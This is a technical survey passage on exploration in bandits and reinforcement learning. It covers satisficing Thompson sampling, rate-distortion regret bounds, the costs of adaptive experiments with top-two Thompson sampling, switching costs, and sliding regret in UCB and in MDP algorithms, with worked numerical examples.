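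In simulations with 250 arms and a tolerance of 0.05, satisficing Thompson sampling reduced the loss per round much faster in the early rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling did, both with and without noise. Without noise, an agent with this tolerance needs about 20 pulls to find a satisfactory arm and then loses about 0.025 per round. Ordinary Thompson sampling eventually finds the best arm, but by a rough calculation it needs about 4,500 rounds to make up for its longer search.

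Russo and Van Roy also simulated 400 advertisements over 50 rounds. Each advertisement's reward depended on two features shared by many advertisements and on an effect unique to it. Satisficing Thompson sampling earned an average reward of 1.21 per round, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A version that satisficed but ignored the shared features earned 0.79, so most of the improvement required both satisficing and a good model of how the advertisements were related.

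### What the regret bound contains

For any algorithm and any satisficing action Ã, Russo and Van Roy prove that

discounted regret ≤ E[R⋆ − R̃]/(1−γ) + √( Γ · I(Ã; θ) / (1−γ²) ).

Here θ is the unknown environment, R⋆ is the best mean reward, and R̃ is the mean reward of Ã. The first term is what the agent would lose if it took Ã from the first round. The second term is an upper bound on what it loses while it learns which action Ã is.

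I(Ã; θ) is the mutual information between the action and the environment, which measures how much the agent must learn about the environment to act as Ã would. In a bandit with a million equally promising arms, identifying the best takes about 20 bits. Identifying the first arm within 0.1 of the best takes 4.7 bits, however many arms there are. (The formula itself uses natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.)

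Γ, the information ratio, measures how much reward the agent gives up for this information. Each round's ratio is the square of the expected shortfall against Ã, divided by the information that the round provides about Ã, and Γ is the discounted average of these ratios. The proof uses the fact that the agent can't gain more information about Ã over its lifetime than I(Ã; θ). Its total loss is therefore limited if it loses little reward for each bit and needs only a few bits.

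In a linear bandit where p features determine the mean reward and all rewards lie between −½ and ½, Γ is at most p/2 for satisficing Thompson sampling. This bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, because pulling one arm also provides information about the others.

With noisy rewards and infinitely many unrelated arms, the guarantee is much weaker. For a uniform prior and D = 0.1, it allows a discounted regret of about 580 at γ = 0.999, which is worse than Thompson sampling's 500. At γ = 0.9999, it allows about 2,400, compared with 5,000 for Thompson sampling. Russo and Van Roy bound the loss relative to a satisficing arm and show that no algorithm can improve on the order of this bound in the worst case, where the poor arms are only slightly worse than the satisfactory ones and therefore hard to rule out. With a uniform prior, most arms are clearly worse. Their general bound then grows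 like T^(2/3), where T is the effective horizon, but their simulations suggest growth like √T. For T = 10,000, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100. They leave a proof of the √T rate as an open question.

### How many bits is a better action worth?

The bound holds for every choice of Ã, so we can ask which choice makes it smallest. Russo and Van Roy answer with rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. To store an image exactly, a computer needs a certain number of bits. If small errors are acceptable, it needs fewer, and the rate-distortion function gives the minimum for each level of error. For a learning agent, the environment takes the place of the image and the lost reward takes the place of the error:

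R(D) = the smallest I(Ã; θ) over all actions Ã with E[R⋆ − R̃] ≤ D.

R(0) is the information needed to take the best action. As D increases, R(D) falls, steeply at first and then more slowly. Improvements close to the optimum therefore require the most information per unit of reward.

Russo and Van Roy give an example with normally distributed beliefs, in which Ã is the action that would be best if someone had added a little random noise to the environment. With 10 features and rewards on a scale of about 1, a tolerance of 0.1 requires at most 33 bits of information, however many actions there are. Halving the tolerance raises this limit to 43 bits, about one more bit per feature.

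The agent decides how much information to gather by balancing the discounted loss from settling, D/(1−γ), against the loss from learning, √(Γ·R(D)/(1−γ²)). As γ approaches 1, the loss from settling grows faster, so an agent that values future rewards more should choose a smaller D and gather more information.

Russo and Van Roy point out a limit to the comparison with compression: a learner may lose far more reward to gain some bits than others, whereas every bit of a file takes the same resources to send. Suppose that one of 1,024 arms gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. By a standard formula, an agent needs only 4 bits to pick the right arm half of the time. But each failed pull rules out just one arm, so it takes 512 pulls to reach that accuracy. In the bandit with uniform rewards, 4.7 bits were enough to identify an arm within 0.1 of the best, and gaining them took ten pulls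 on average. The information ratio Γ has to account for this difference.

### Agents that never finish learning

The same idea applies to agents that learn indefinitely. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a learning target χ as whatever the agent is trying to learn about, such as the bias of a coin. A target policy specifies how an agent that knew χ would act. Regret relative to the target, averaged over T steps, is

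(average reward of the target policy) − (average reward of the agent).

The choice of target determines whether this regret can go to zero. Suppose an agent predicts tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. An ideal predictor's regret goes to zero if the target is the bias, but never if the target is the complete list of future tosses, because no amount of data reveals the list in advance. If there is no target, the regret is zero from the start and is uninformative. Kumar and colleagues therefore look for a target that the agent can learn in a reasonable time and act on with little computation, and that lets it earn enough reward once known.

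A target must also be a fact about the environment. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) requires that no history can provide more information about the target than the environment does.

For an ideal predictor, Kumar and colleagues give a bound that holds for every tolerance ε:

average regret after T steps ≤ H_ε(χ)/T + ε.

H_ε(χ) is the information needed for an approximation of the target whose predictions are within ε of those based on the target itself. A rough approximation needs little information but leaves a permanent error of ε, while a finer one takes longer to learn. In a version of the coin example, the best choice of ε gives an upper bound on average regret of 0.032 nats per prediction after 100 tosses and 0.0043 after 1,000. The bound assumes that the predictor has unlimited memory and that its predictions don't affect the data. It therefore includes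 the loss from not yet knowing something, but none from exploratory actions.

An agent with limited memory may never stop incurring regret. Kumar and colleagues consider an agent that sees a sequence of bits and predicts the next one, where each bit differs from the previous one with a fixed but unknown probability p. An agent with enough memory can estimate p, but one that can store only one bit keeps the latest observation and relies on its prior for p. Suppose p is either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. The average is 0.6, so the one-bit agent always predicts a change and is right 60% of the time on average. An agent that knew p would be right 80% of the time, so the one-bit agent loses an average of 0.2 per step forever. Giving up reward to measure p would be pointless, because the agent can't store the estimate.

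Kumar and colleagues judge agents by long-run average reward, which isn't affected by a finite total loss from exploration. However, an agent that keeps forgetting and relearning the same things loses reward each time it relearns them, and this lowers the average.

In a changing environment, even an agent with plenty of memory needs a steady supply of information. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) extends the rate-distortion function to this case, defining it as the number of bits per round that the agent must receive to keep its average loss below D. Suppose one of 16 arms is the best, and each round there is a 1% chance that a different arm, picked at random, replaces it. The agent needs about 0.12 bits per round to track the best arm exactly, or fewer if it tolerates some loss.

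### Targets that grow

A fixed target limits how good an agent can become. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, study a bandit in which an agent should keep raising its target. An action can switch on any finite set of features from an infinite list, and its mean reward is the sum of their values. Each value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16% of the features raise the mean reward.

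Thompson sampling fails badly here. It draws a value for every feature and switches on those with a positive draw. About 16% of the features it has no data on get a positive draw by chance, but their true values still average −1. With 1,000 such features, it switches on about 159 of them, and its expected loss is about 159 in a single round. With infinitely many, it can't produce a valid action. An agent that considers only the first 10 features avoids this, but its expected reward is at most about 0.83 per round, even with perfect knowledge of those features.

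Zhu and Van Roy instead let the agent apply Thompson sampling to a list of features that grows over time. To measure its progress, they define the bit-equivalent of a reward level as the least information about the environment needed to choose an action with that expected reward. In a bandit with a million arms, the bit-equivalent never exceeds 20 bits. For the bandit they study, they prove that some schedule for lengthening the list makes the agent's average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time, which is the fastest possible rate. The designer has to supply the schedule, and Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that this may make the method fragile in practice. Their definition also covers only bandits.

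*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and Kumar, 2024) extends the approach to agents that use neural networks. The agent tracks its uncertainty about the optimal value function, so it can learn a satisficing policy without planning through a model of the environment. The paper describes its experiments as simple and illustrative, so it remains uncertain how well learning targets work in large problems.

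### Choosing the tolerance

The designer has to set the tolerance before knowing how hard good actions are to find. In the first bandit, at γ = 0.99, a tolerance of either 0.01 or 0.5 leads to a discounted regret of about 25, compared with 9 for the best tolerance. A wrong belief about the highest possible reward is more harmful. If the agent expects some arms to give 1 and accepts only those above 0.9, but no arm gives more than 0.8, it never settles on one.

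Where a formula exists, the designer can derive the tolerance from the time available, as with √(1−γ) above. Russo and Van Roy used 3/√T in one set of simulations and call the constant 3 somewhat ad hoc. More complicated problems usually have no such formula.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the agent work out its own target in every round. The designer sets only a number β, which expresses how much information a reduction in loss is worth. Given its current beliefs, the agent looks for the target action Ã that minimizes

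(information still needed to identify Ã) + β · (expected squared loss of Ã).

It solves this problem with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for computing rate-distortion functions. The algorithm starts with a probability p(a|e) for each action a in each possible environment e, for example equal probabilities, and repeats two steps:

1. Average p(a|e) over the agent's beliefs about e to get q(a), the overall probability of each action.
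2. Set the new p(a|e) in proportion to q(a) · exp(−β · (loss of a in e)²).

The first step favours actions that do well in many environments, since the agent can choose them without knowing which environment it is in. The second step favours actions with a small loss in environment e. The agent then draws an environment from its beliefs and samples an action using that environment's probabilities. At β = 0 the agent has no reason to learn anything, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary Thompson sampling.

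Suppose there are two arms and two equally likely environments, and a different arm is better in each. With a gap of 0.1 between the arms and β = 100, the target is the better arm 73% of the time. This requires 0.16 bits instead of the full bit needed to pick the better arm every time, and loses 0.027 per round on average. With a gap of 0.5, the target is almost always the better arm. The agent therefore ignores small differences and learns about large ones with the same β, so a designer doesn't have to arrange this by hand for each problem.

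Arumugam and Van Roy prove a bound on the discounted regret of this method, and in some of their experiments it identified the best policy faster than Thompson sampling. But the designer still has to choose β. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula for the target, so an agent with 100 rounds left and one with a million would pick the same target unless the designer adjusts β. The formula also weights every bit equally, so a few bits that take ten pulls to learn count the same as a few that take 512.

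## How long should an experiment run if its length has a price?

A tolerance sets which improvements are too small for an agent to look for. An experiment can also last too long because its length has drawbacks of its own, such as the staff time it takes or the delay in giving everyone the better treatment. Low-regret algorithms rarely try poor arms, because each trial of one loses reward, so they gather evidence against those arms slowly. Best-arm identification gathers that evidence quickly but doesn't count the reward lost on poor arms in the meantime.

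### The price of certainty

Suppose one treatment is better than another by 0.2 on average, and individual outcomes vary around each average with a variance of 1. After N₁ patients on one treatment and N₂ on the other, a standard measure of the evidence is

Z = (difference in average outcome) / √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂).

If the experimenter requires Z = 6, which luck alone would produce about once in a billion experiments, then 1/N₁ + 1/N₂ typically has to fall to 1/900. An even split requires 1,800 patients on each treatment, or 3,600 in total, and loses 360. If 90% of patients get the better treatment, the experiment requires 10,000 patients but loses only 200. No split can reach Z = 6 with fewer than 900 patients on the worse treatment, so the loss never falls below 180.

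A regret minimiser moves towards that lower limit, but takes longer. At the Lai–Robbins minimum, it gives the worse treatment to about 50 ln t of the first t patients, so that number reaches 900 only after some 66 million patients.

Best-arm identification in its fixed-confidence form asks for the fewest trials, on average, after which the agent recommends the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. Garivier and Kaufmann worked out the limit in 2016. For small δ, the expected number of trials is at least about T⋆ · ln(1/δ), where

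1/T⋆ = max over p of min over ν of Σₐ p(a) · d(μ(a), ν(a)).

Here p(a) is the share of trials on arm a, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ν is any alternative set of means under which a different arm would be best. For any choice of shares, some alternative is hardest to rule out, and the experimenter picks the shares that make that alternative as easy to rule out as possible. For the two treatments, an even split is best and T⋆ is 200.

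Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification*, built an early bridge between the two goals. Their algorithm, UCB-α, computes a margin of error ε for each arm, which shrinks roughly like 1/√n after n trials. It pulls the arm with the highest value of

average + α·ε,

and it stops when one arm's average minus its ε exceeds the other's average plus its ε. The pulling rule keeps the two indices about level, so the wide intervals never separate. For α above 1, the narrower intervals used for stopping eventually do. Until then, the better arm can have at most about ((α + 1)/(α − 1))² times as many trials as the worse one. That is 9 times as many at α = 2 and 441 times at α = 1.1. At α = 1, which is ordinary UCB, the ratio has no limit and neither does the guaranteed length.

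For outcomes with variance σ² and a gap of Δ between the arms' means, the leading term of UCB-α's regret bound rises from 8σ²/Δ · ln(1/δ) when α is near 1 to 32σ²/Δ · ln(1/δ) when α is very large and the algorithm alternates between the arms. An algorithm that splits trials evenly and uses a tighter stopping rule has a bound of 16σ²/Δ · ln(1/δ). These are only upper bounds, so they don't establish which algorithm has less regret. In 1,000 simulated experiments, UCB-α with a small α had less regret than even splitting but took longer to decide.

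The parameter α moves the experiment along the trade-off, but the experimenter still needs to know which point to choose.

### A cost per person, before and after the experiment

Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, derive that choice from explicit prices. Their model has a population of n people and k arms. The experimenter treats people one at a time and sees each outcome before treating the next person. At any time τ the experimenter may stop and pick one arm for everyone left, with no chance to change it later. The total cost is the expected value of

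C(a₀) + C(a₁) + … + C(a_(τ−1)) + (n − τ) · W(â),

where C(a) is the cost of giving arm a to one person during the experiment, W(a) is the cost per person afterwards, and â is the arm the experimenter deploys. W is zero only for the best arm.

Different goals correspond to different choices of C and W. An engineer who compares designs in a simulator can set C(a) to the computing time for one run of design a and W(a) to 1 for every wrong design. In the length-regret objective, C(a) = c + Δ(a) and W(a) = Δ(a), so the total is

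c · (expected length of the experiment) + (regret over the whole population).

The price c is what one more person in the experiment costs beyond any loss from a poor treatment.

In a large population of n people, a wrong final choice causes a large total loss. Qin and Russo's experiment therefore stops only when Z²/2, for the leading arm against each rival, exceeds a threshold that grows like ln n. The chance of deploying a wrong arm is then of order 1/n, and the mistake affects at most n people, so the expected loss from it stays bounded as n grows. The cost of the experiment itself grows like ln n, so it makes up nearly all of the total cost when n is large.

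### What the prices change

The shares of trials that minimise this cost meet two conditions. The first is information balance, which requires the evidence against every inferior arm to grow at the same rate. For normally distributed outcomes with equal variances,

Δ(a)² / (1/β + 1/p(a))

must be the same for every inferior arm a, where β is the share of trials on the best arm. The experiment can't stop until the weakest comparison passes the threshold, so extra evidence against an obviously bad arm doesn't bring the end any closer.

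The costs enter through the other condition, which sets β:

β² = Σₐ p(a)² · C(a)/C(a⋆), summed over the inferior arms,

where a⋆ is the best arm. Qin and Russo's central finding is that the experimenter's prices affect the allocation only through this one number. Once β is fixed, information balance determines the rest.

With two arms, the condition requires the better arm to get √((c + Δ)/c) times as many trials as the worse one. For the two treatments above, with a gap of 0.2, a price of c = 0.0025 gives a ratio of √81 = 9, which is the 90:10 split. The total cost of that split is 0.0025 × 10,000 + 200 = 225, compared with 369 for the even split. At c = 1 the ratio is only 1.1, because the price of each person's time outweighs the difference between the treatments.

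The lowest possible total cost is about

ln n · Σₐ C(a) / d(μ(a), m(a)), summed over the inferior arms,

where m(a) is the average of μ⋆ and μ(a), weighted by the shares β and p(a). To reject arm a, the experimenter has to rule out a world in which it and the best arm both have the mean m(a). As c approaches 0, β approaches 1 and m(a) approaches μ⋆, which turns the formula into the Lai–Robbins bound. If every trial costs 1 whatever the arm, the formula equals Garivier and Kaufmann's T⋆ multiplied by ln n, which corresponds to an error probability of 1/n. Their expression looks quite different. Qin and Russo connected the two by letting the sceptic choose among alternatives at random, which gives the game a unique equilibrium.

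### Top-two Thompson sampling

The best shares depend on the unknown gaps, so the experimenter can't calculate them in advance. Ordinary Thompson sampling doesn't approach them either when length matters, because it plays the leading arm almost exclusively once it is fairly confident. Top-two Thompson sampling, which Russo had proposed earlier for best-arm identification, changes this by making a second arm compete for each trial:

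1. Draw a plausible mean for every arm from the current beliefs. The arm with the highest draw is the leader.
2. Repeat the draws until a different arm comes out highest. That arm is the challenger.
3. Toss a biased coin to choose between the leader and the challenger, and give the chosen arm to the next person.
4. Update the beliefs, and stop if the evidence against every rival of the arm with the highest average has passed the threshold.

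An arm with overwhelming evidence against it hardly ever becomes the challenger, so the trials go to arms with weaker evidence against them and the evidence evens out. The coin controls the share of the best arm. Qin and Russo choose the leader with probability

p(challenger)·C(challenger) / [p(leader)·C(leader) + p(challenger)·C(challenger)],

where p is now an arm's share of the trials so far and C its estimated cost. In the two-treatment example with c = 0.0025, an even split so far would give the leader a probability of 99%, which pushes its share up. At 90:10 the probability is exactly 90%, so the split stays there.

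A coin with a fixed probability β also works reasonably well. Qin and Russo prove that, for normal outcomes and a large population, a β of at least 1/3 makes the experiment at most 1/(1 − β) times as long as the shortest one and keeps regret to at most 1/β times the minimum. With a fair coin, both length and regret are therefore at most twice their minimums.

### A population of 100 million

Qin and Russo simulated six arms with means 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a population of 100 million. They averaged 10,000 runs and varied the leader's probability from 0.1 to 0.99. If outcomes have a variance of 1, their formulas for large populations give the theoretical values below. The price column shows the c at which each share is the best choice.

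| Share of trials on the best arm | Price c | People in the experiment | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.446 | very large | 4,150 | 622 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 4,200 | 581 |
| 0.7 | 0.024 | 5,500 | 487 |
| 0.9 | 0.0014 | 14,200 | 437 |
| 0.99 | 0.000011 | 135,000 | 422 |

No consistent policy can reduce the leading term of regret below about 421. Reducing the share from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the experiment almost 90% shorter and raises regret by less than 4%. Even an experimenter who cares only about length gains little by going from 0.5 to 0.446, which shortens the experiment by about 50 people and adds 41 to the regret. A share below 0.446 makes the experiment longer and the regret higher.

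When the best arm gets half of the trials, the second-best arm gets 78% of the rest and the worst arm gets less than 2%. If the experimenter divided the remaining trials evenly among the five inferior arms, the same formulas would give an experiment of about 11,000 people with a regret of 3,300. Most of the extra regret comes from testing clearly bad arms while evidence builds up against the second-best arm. ε-greedy, which Qin and Russo used for comparison, spreads its exploration evenly.

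Qin and Russo warn that results for very large populations can hide factors that matter in a particular experiment. The stopping threshold in their proof has terms besides ln n. For the six arms, ln n is 18, but the full threshold is about 62 by the time 4,000 people have had a treatment, which would make the experiment more than three times as long as in the table. For the simulation, they used a simpler threshold for which they give no proof.

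They also acknowledge that the theory covers the cost of identifying the best arm conclusively, but doing so may not be worthwhile. If the population for the same two treatments were 1,000, even the fastest conclusive experiment would need more people than that, about 1,380. Splitting all 1,000 evenly between the treatments would lose 100. A trial with only 50 people on each treatment would pick the better one 84% of the time, and its expected loss would be about 39, including the loss from later patients given the wrong treatment.

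The optimality proof for top-two Thompson sampling assumes normal outcomes, no two arms with equal means, and a cost per person that stays below a fixed ceiling for every possible set of means. The length-regret cost violates the last assumption if the gaps between means can be arbitrarily large. Extending the proof to non-normal outcomes remains an open problem, although the conditions on the shares cover several common distributions, such as outcomes of 0 or 1.

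### When the length is already fixed

Many experiments end on a date set in advance, and Qin and Russo know of no equally sharp theory for them. The experimenter still has to weigh losses during the experiment against losses after it. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) suggests counting the people in each phase. Simple regret should dominate if far more people will receive the final policy than take part in the experiment, and cumulative regret should dominate in the opposite case. The paper's planning method, RHO, weights the two kinds of regret by those headcounts.

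*AExGym* (2024) shows the trade-off on data from a Pennsylvania experiment with bonuses for unemployed people who found work. Top-two Thompson sampling assigned treatments in five batches of 10,000 samples, with the probability of assigning the leader varied from 0.2 to 1. Setting it to 1, which is ordinary Thompson sampling, gave the lowest regret during the experiment. Lower values gave more regret but a better final policy. Because the length was fixed, the extra exploration could improve only the final policy and couldn't shorten the experiment.

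### Steps spent reaching the data

In an MDP, an agent in the real environment has to travel through familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one, and those steps lengthen the experiment without adding data. An agent can skip these steps if it has a simulator that can sample any action in any state, which Chen and colleagues call a generative model.

Zhang, Tang and Yao, in *Explicit Planning for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper, treat the choice of route as a planning problem. The designer first specifies a demand table D, which lists how many more samples the agent needs of each action in each state. The exploration cost in their sense is the expected number of steps until every entry is zero. The lowest possible cost K satisfies

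K(D; s, a) = 1 + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · min_a′ K(D′; s′, a′),

with K = 0 once D is empty. D′ is the table after the agent has taken action a in state s, which reduces that entry by 1 unless it was already 0. Their algorithm, Value Iteration for Exploration Cost, solves this equation from the emptiest table to the fullest.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a tower. The agent starts at the bottom of a staircase and on each floor can climb further or step across to a bandit with m arms. Pulling any arm gives a sample and drops the agent to the bandit one floor below, or from the lowest floor back to the start. The agent does best by climbing to the top and sampling one arm on every floor on the way down. With h floors, one round trip takes 2h steps and yields h samples, so collecting d samples of every arm takes 2hmd steps.

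An agent that always heads for the nearest bandit with missing data finishes the first floor before going higher. Each sample on floor f then takes a round trip of 2f steps, so the total for h floors is h(h + 1)md steps. For 50 floors, 3 arms and 10 samples per arm, this is 76,500 steps, compared with 3,000 for the best plan. Zhang and colleagues call this a distance trap. In a reward trap, an agent instead keeps returning to states it already knows well because they give high rewards. Zhang and colleagues argue that several standard exploration methods can fall into these traps by following a fixed score instead of planning the whole route.

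ε-greedy does even worse if the first floor gives a small certain reward and the top floor a rare but huge one. Once the agent has found the small reward, its chance of reaching the top on any one trip is (ε/2)^(h−1). With only 5 floors and ε = 0.1, that is 1 in 160,000.

Exact planning is rarely practical. If there are 5 states and 2 actions, and each action needs 10 samples in each state, there are about 26 billion possible demand tables. Even with predictable transitions and at most one sample needed per action, the task is as hard as finding the shortest route through a required set of streets, which has no known efficient general method. The equation also uses the transition probabilities, which a learner must estimate. Zhang and colleagues suggest planning with the current estimates and replanning as data come in.

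This objective adds a penalty of 1 for each step, whatever reward the agent earns or loses on it. Only length matters, as in the length-regret objective when c is very large. The designer must also decide beforehand how many samples are enough, whereas Qin and Russo's experimenter decides when to stop based on the evidence.

### Changing the policy less often

Length can be cheap while each change of policy is expensive. A hospital has to retrain staff when its treatment rule changes, and a company may have to review every new version of its software before release. The switching cost counts these changes:

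number of times t at which πₜ₊₁ differs from πₜ.

A single policy can still assign different arms to different people. Top-two Thompson sampling with fixed beliefs, for example, is one randomised rule, however often it switches between arms. The switching cost rises only when the rule changes.

An agent can limit how often it changes its policy by keeping the policy until, for some state and action, it has twice as many observations as when it last computed the policy. A first observation also triggers an update. Over a million steps, each pair of state and action can trigger at most 20 updates. With 5 states and 3 actions, the agent therefore changes its policy at most 300 times, while an agent that updates after every step could change it a million times.

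Waiting makes the agent act on old data, but for each state and action it always uses at least half of its observations. An exploration bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations used, is therefore at most √2 times as large as it would be with all the data. In regret bounds that sum these bonuses, the leading term grows by at most the same factor.

Updating after a fixed number of observations is simpler than doubling but requires more updates in a long run. Qin and Russo updated the beliefs in their six-arm simulation only after every 500 observations, to save computing time. At that rate, an experiment with 4,150 people would have about eight updates, and one with 135,000 would have about 270. With doubling, the intervals between updates grow as the agent learns, so mistakes can also last longer. An agent that has wrongly favoured one arm for 100,000 rounds may have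 to pull it 100,000 more times before it can reconsider.

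## Does it matter when the losses come and who bears them?

An agent that rarely updates its policy makes its mistakes in long stretches. Its cumulative regret, the sum of its losses, would be the same if it spread those mistakes over the whole run. The sum also doesn't depend on whether the losses fall on one person or on a thousand.

### Smooth and bumpy runs

KL-UCB and Thompson sampling both attain the Lai–Robbins bound, so with two arms that succeed 85% and 80% of the time, they have the same leading regret term of about 76 over a million rounds. But the timing of the losses within a run can differ greatly. *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (Boone, 2023) plots a single run of Thompson sampling on these two arms and one of UCB, the simpler relative of KL-UCB. Thompson sampling's regret rises smoothly because it pulls the worse arm only now and then, while UCB's rises in bumps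 because it pulls the worse arm several times in a row.

Boone measures this with the sliding regret. For a window of T rounds it is

S(T) = limsup (Δₜ₊₁ + Δₜ₊₂ + … + Δₜ₊T) as t → ∞,

which is the largest loss that windows of this length keep reaching, however late in the run. If two arms have a gap of Δ, then S(T) lies between Δ and T·Δ for any algorithm whose expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds in every bandit. It can't be lower than Δ because such an algorithm never stops going back to the worse arm. It reaches T·Δ if there are always more windows to come in which every pull is a bad one. Boone proves that Thompson sampling has the lowest possible sliding regret and UCB the highest. For a gap of 0.05 and windows of 100 rounds, the two values are 0.05 and 5.

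### Why UCB repeats a bad pull

At round t, UCB's index for an arm with n pulls is the arm's average reward plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n). Late in a run, the two arms' indices are almost equal. The better arm has so many pulls that its index hardly moves, so the next choice depends on how the latest pull changed the worse arm's index.

Let μ be the mean of the worse arm, n the number of times it has been pulled, and Δ the gap between the two arms' means. A success raises the worse arm's average by about (1 − μ)/n, while the extra pull reduces its bonus by about Δ/(2n). With means of 0.85 and 0.80, a success raises the index by about (0.2 − 0.025)/n = 0.175/n, and a failure lowers it by about (0.8 + 0.025)/n = 0.825/n. After a success, the worse arm still has the highest index, so UCB pulls it again.

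Once UCB has switched to the worse arm, the chance that it pulls that arm at least T times in a row is at least about μ^T. For ten pulls this is 11%, and the chance doesn't shrink as the run goes on. UCB returns to the worse arm infinitely often, so with probability 1 it keeps producing streaks of ten, 100 or 1,000 bad pulls. For any fixed T, some windows of T pulls therefore fall entirely within such streaks, however late in the run, so the sliding regret is T·Δ.

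A lucky streak also makes UCB insensitive to the next few rewards. After ten successes in a row, the worse arm's index is ahead by about 1.75/n. Even two failures would leave it ahead by 0.1/n, so UCB pulls the arm at least three more times whatever the rewards are.

The same argument applies to KL-UCB and several other index rules. For KL-UCB, the 0.025 in the calculation becomes 0.026, so its streaks are almost the same as UCB's even though it explores much less in total.

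### Why Thompson sampling doesn't

Once Thompson sampling has good estimates of both arms, it pulls the worse one with probability roughly e^(−n·d), where n is the number of times it has already pulled that arm and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arms, about 0.009 here. After t total pulls, n is near ln t / d, so this probability is close to 1/t, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of t. By then, a few more results from the worse arm hardly change the agent's beliefs, so another bad pull is about as unlikely right after a bad pull as at any other time.

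The chance of a bad pull at round t is of order 1/t, and the chance of two in the same window is of order 1/t². The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so single bad pulls never stop. The sum of 1/t² is finite, so with probability 1 only finitely many windows contain two bad pulls, and the largest loss that keeps recurring is a single gap.

Boone states more generally that if the chance of a bad pull stays below the order of t^(−c), whatever happened in the last few rounds, the sliding regret is at most 1/c gaps, rounded down. With c = 0.4, for example, it is at most two gaps. A second randomised algorithm, MED, also has the lowest possible sliding regret, but randomising doesn't guarantee this. In Boone's simulations, the regret curve of EXP3, another randomised algorithm, fell between the smooth and the bumpy kind, and the proofs don't cover EXP3.

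### How long a streak lasts on average

The sliding regret doesn't show how rare the long streaks are, so Boone also uses the regret of exploration. This is the expected loss over the T rounds that begin when the agent switches from the best arm to a worse one, in the limit of late switches. For Thompson sampling, it equals the gap. For UCB, it is at least the gap multiplied by the average length of a random walk that rises by 0.175 after a success, falls by 0.825 after a failure, and stops when it reaches zero or below, or after T rounds.

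In this example, about 59% of the streaks end within four pulls. But the average streak lasts about 19 if the window is long enough, because about 4% of streaks last more than 100 pulls. UCB therefore loses about 0.95 on average each time it starts to explore, while Thompson sampling loses 0.05. Boone's formula is only a lower bound, but the losses came close to it in simulations with means of 0.9 and 0.8.

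Near round one million, KL-UCB and Thompson sampling both pull the worse arm about once every 9,000 rounds on average. Thompson sampling mostly makes these pulls one at a time, while KL-UCB makes them in streaks that begin roughly every 170,000 rounds.

If the rounds are patients, a streak means that several people in a row get the drug that already looks worse. Boone calls this unfair to them and says patients could exploit it. Someone who learns that the hospital has just been giving out the worse drug can wait until the streak is over. Under Thompson sampling, waiting gains almost nothing, because knowing the last patient's treatment barely helps predict the next one's.

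Both measures depend only on behavior in the limit, so nothing that happens in any finite number of rounds at the start affects them. Thompson sampling can still have a rare disastrous run that doesn't affect its sliding regret.

### Exploration episodes in an MDP

The corresponding algorithms for MDPs can stay with a bad choice much longer. They keep a set of MDPs that are plausible given the data, find the policy with the highest average reward in the most favourable of these, and follow it for a while. Researchers call each period of following one policy an episode, although the environment doesn't reset when it ends. Most of these algorithms use the doubling rule, which ends an episode once the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state has doubled.

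*Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) examines how this rule affects the timing of losses. An exploration episode begins when the agent drops a policy that earns the best possible average reward from its current state and adopts one that could lead it to a suboptimal action. The regret of exploration is the expected loss over T steps from the start of such an episode, again in the limit of late episodes. Boone and Gaujal introduced this measure in 2023 for MDPs in which every policy keeps visiting every state, and the 2025 definition also covers MDPs in which some policies never reach some states.

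In some MDPs, the agent learns all it needs while following good policies, so it has only finitely many exploration episodes and the measure isn't defined.

Under the doubling rule, the regret of exploration grows in proportion to T. After t steps, the agent has tried a suboptimal action on the order of ln t times. When it starts to explore that action again, it typically has to repeat the action about as many times before it can change its policy. Since ln t has no upper limit, late exploration episodes become longer than any fixed window, and the agent loses reward throughout the window. Boone and Gaujal prove more generally that, in MDPs where every policy keeps visiting every state, the regret of exploration is linear for any low-regret algorithm that waits for a count to rise by an amount that grows without limit before changing its policy, provided that its policies don't use actions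 with vanishing probability. This covers many well-known algorithms, including UCRL2 and KLUCRL, an MDP relative of KL-UCB.

Total regret can still grow logarithmically, because the rule at most roughly doubles the number of times the agent tries a bad action.

### Ending an episode sooner

Boone and Gaujal replace doubling with the vanishing multiplicative rule. Let t₀ be the step at which the episode began, s the current state, a the action the policy takes there, and N(s, a) the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. The episode ends when

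Nₜ(s, a) > (1 + f(t₀)) · max{1, N_t₀(s, a)},

where f is a function between 0 and 1 that shrinks towards zero as t₀ grows. If f were always 1, this would be the doubling rule up to a single visit.

In their experiments, Boone and Gaujal set f(t) to √(ln t / t). The table applies both rules to the two-arm bandit, an MDP with one state. It assumes the agent has pulled the worse arm as often as the Lai–Robbins formula requires by the time it starts exploring that arm again.

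| Step | Pulls of the worse arm so far | Further pulls under doubling | Further pulls under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 31 |
| 1 million | 1,530 | 1,530 | 6 |
| 100 million | 2,040 | 2,040 | 1 |

At step one million, the doubling rule commits the agent to a loss of 76 before it can reconsider, compared with 0.3 under the new rule. More generally, if f shrinks faster than 1/ln t, then f multiplied by the number of bad pulls eventually falls below 1, and one more visit to a rarely used action ends the episode.

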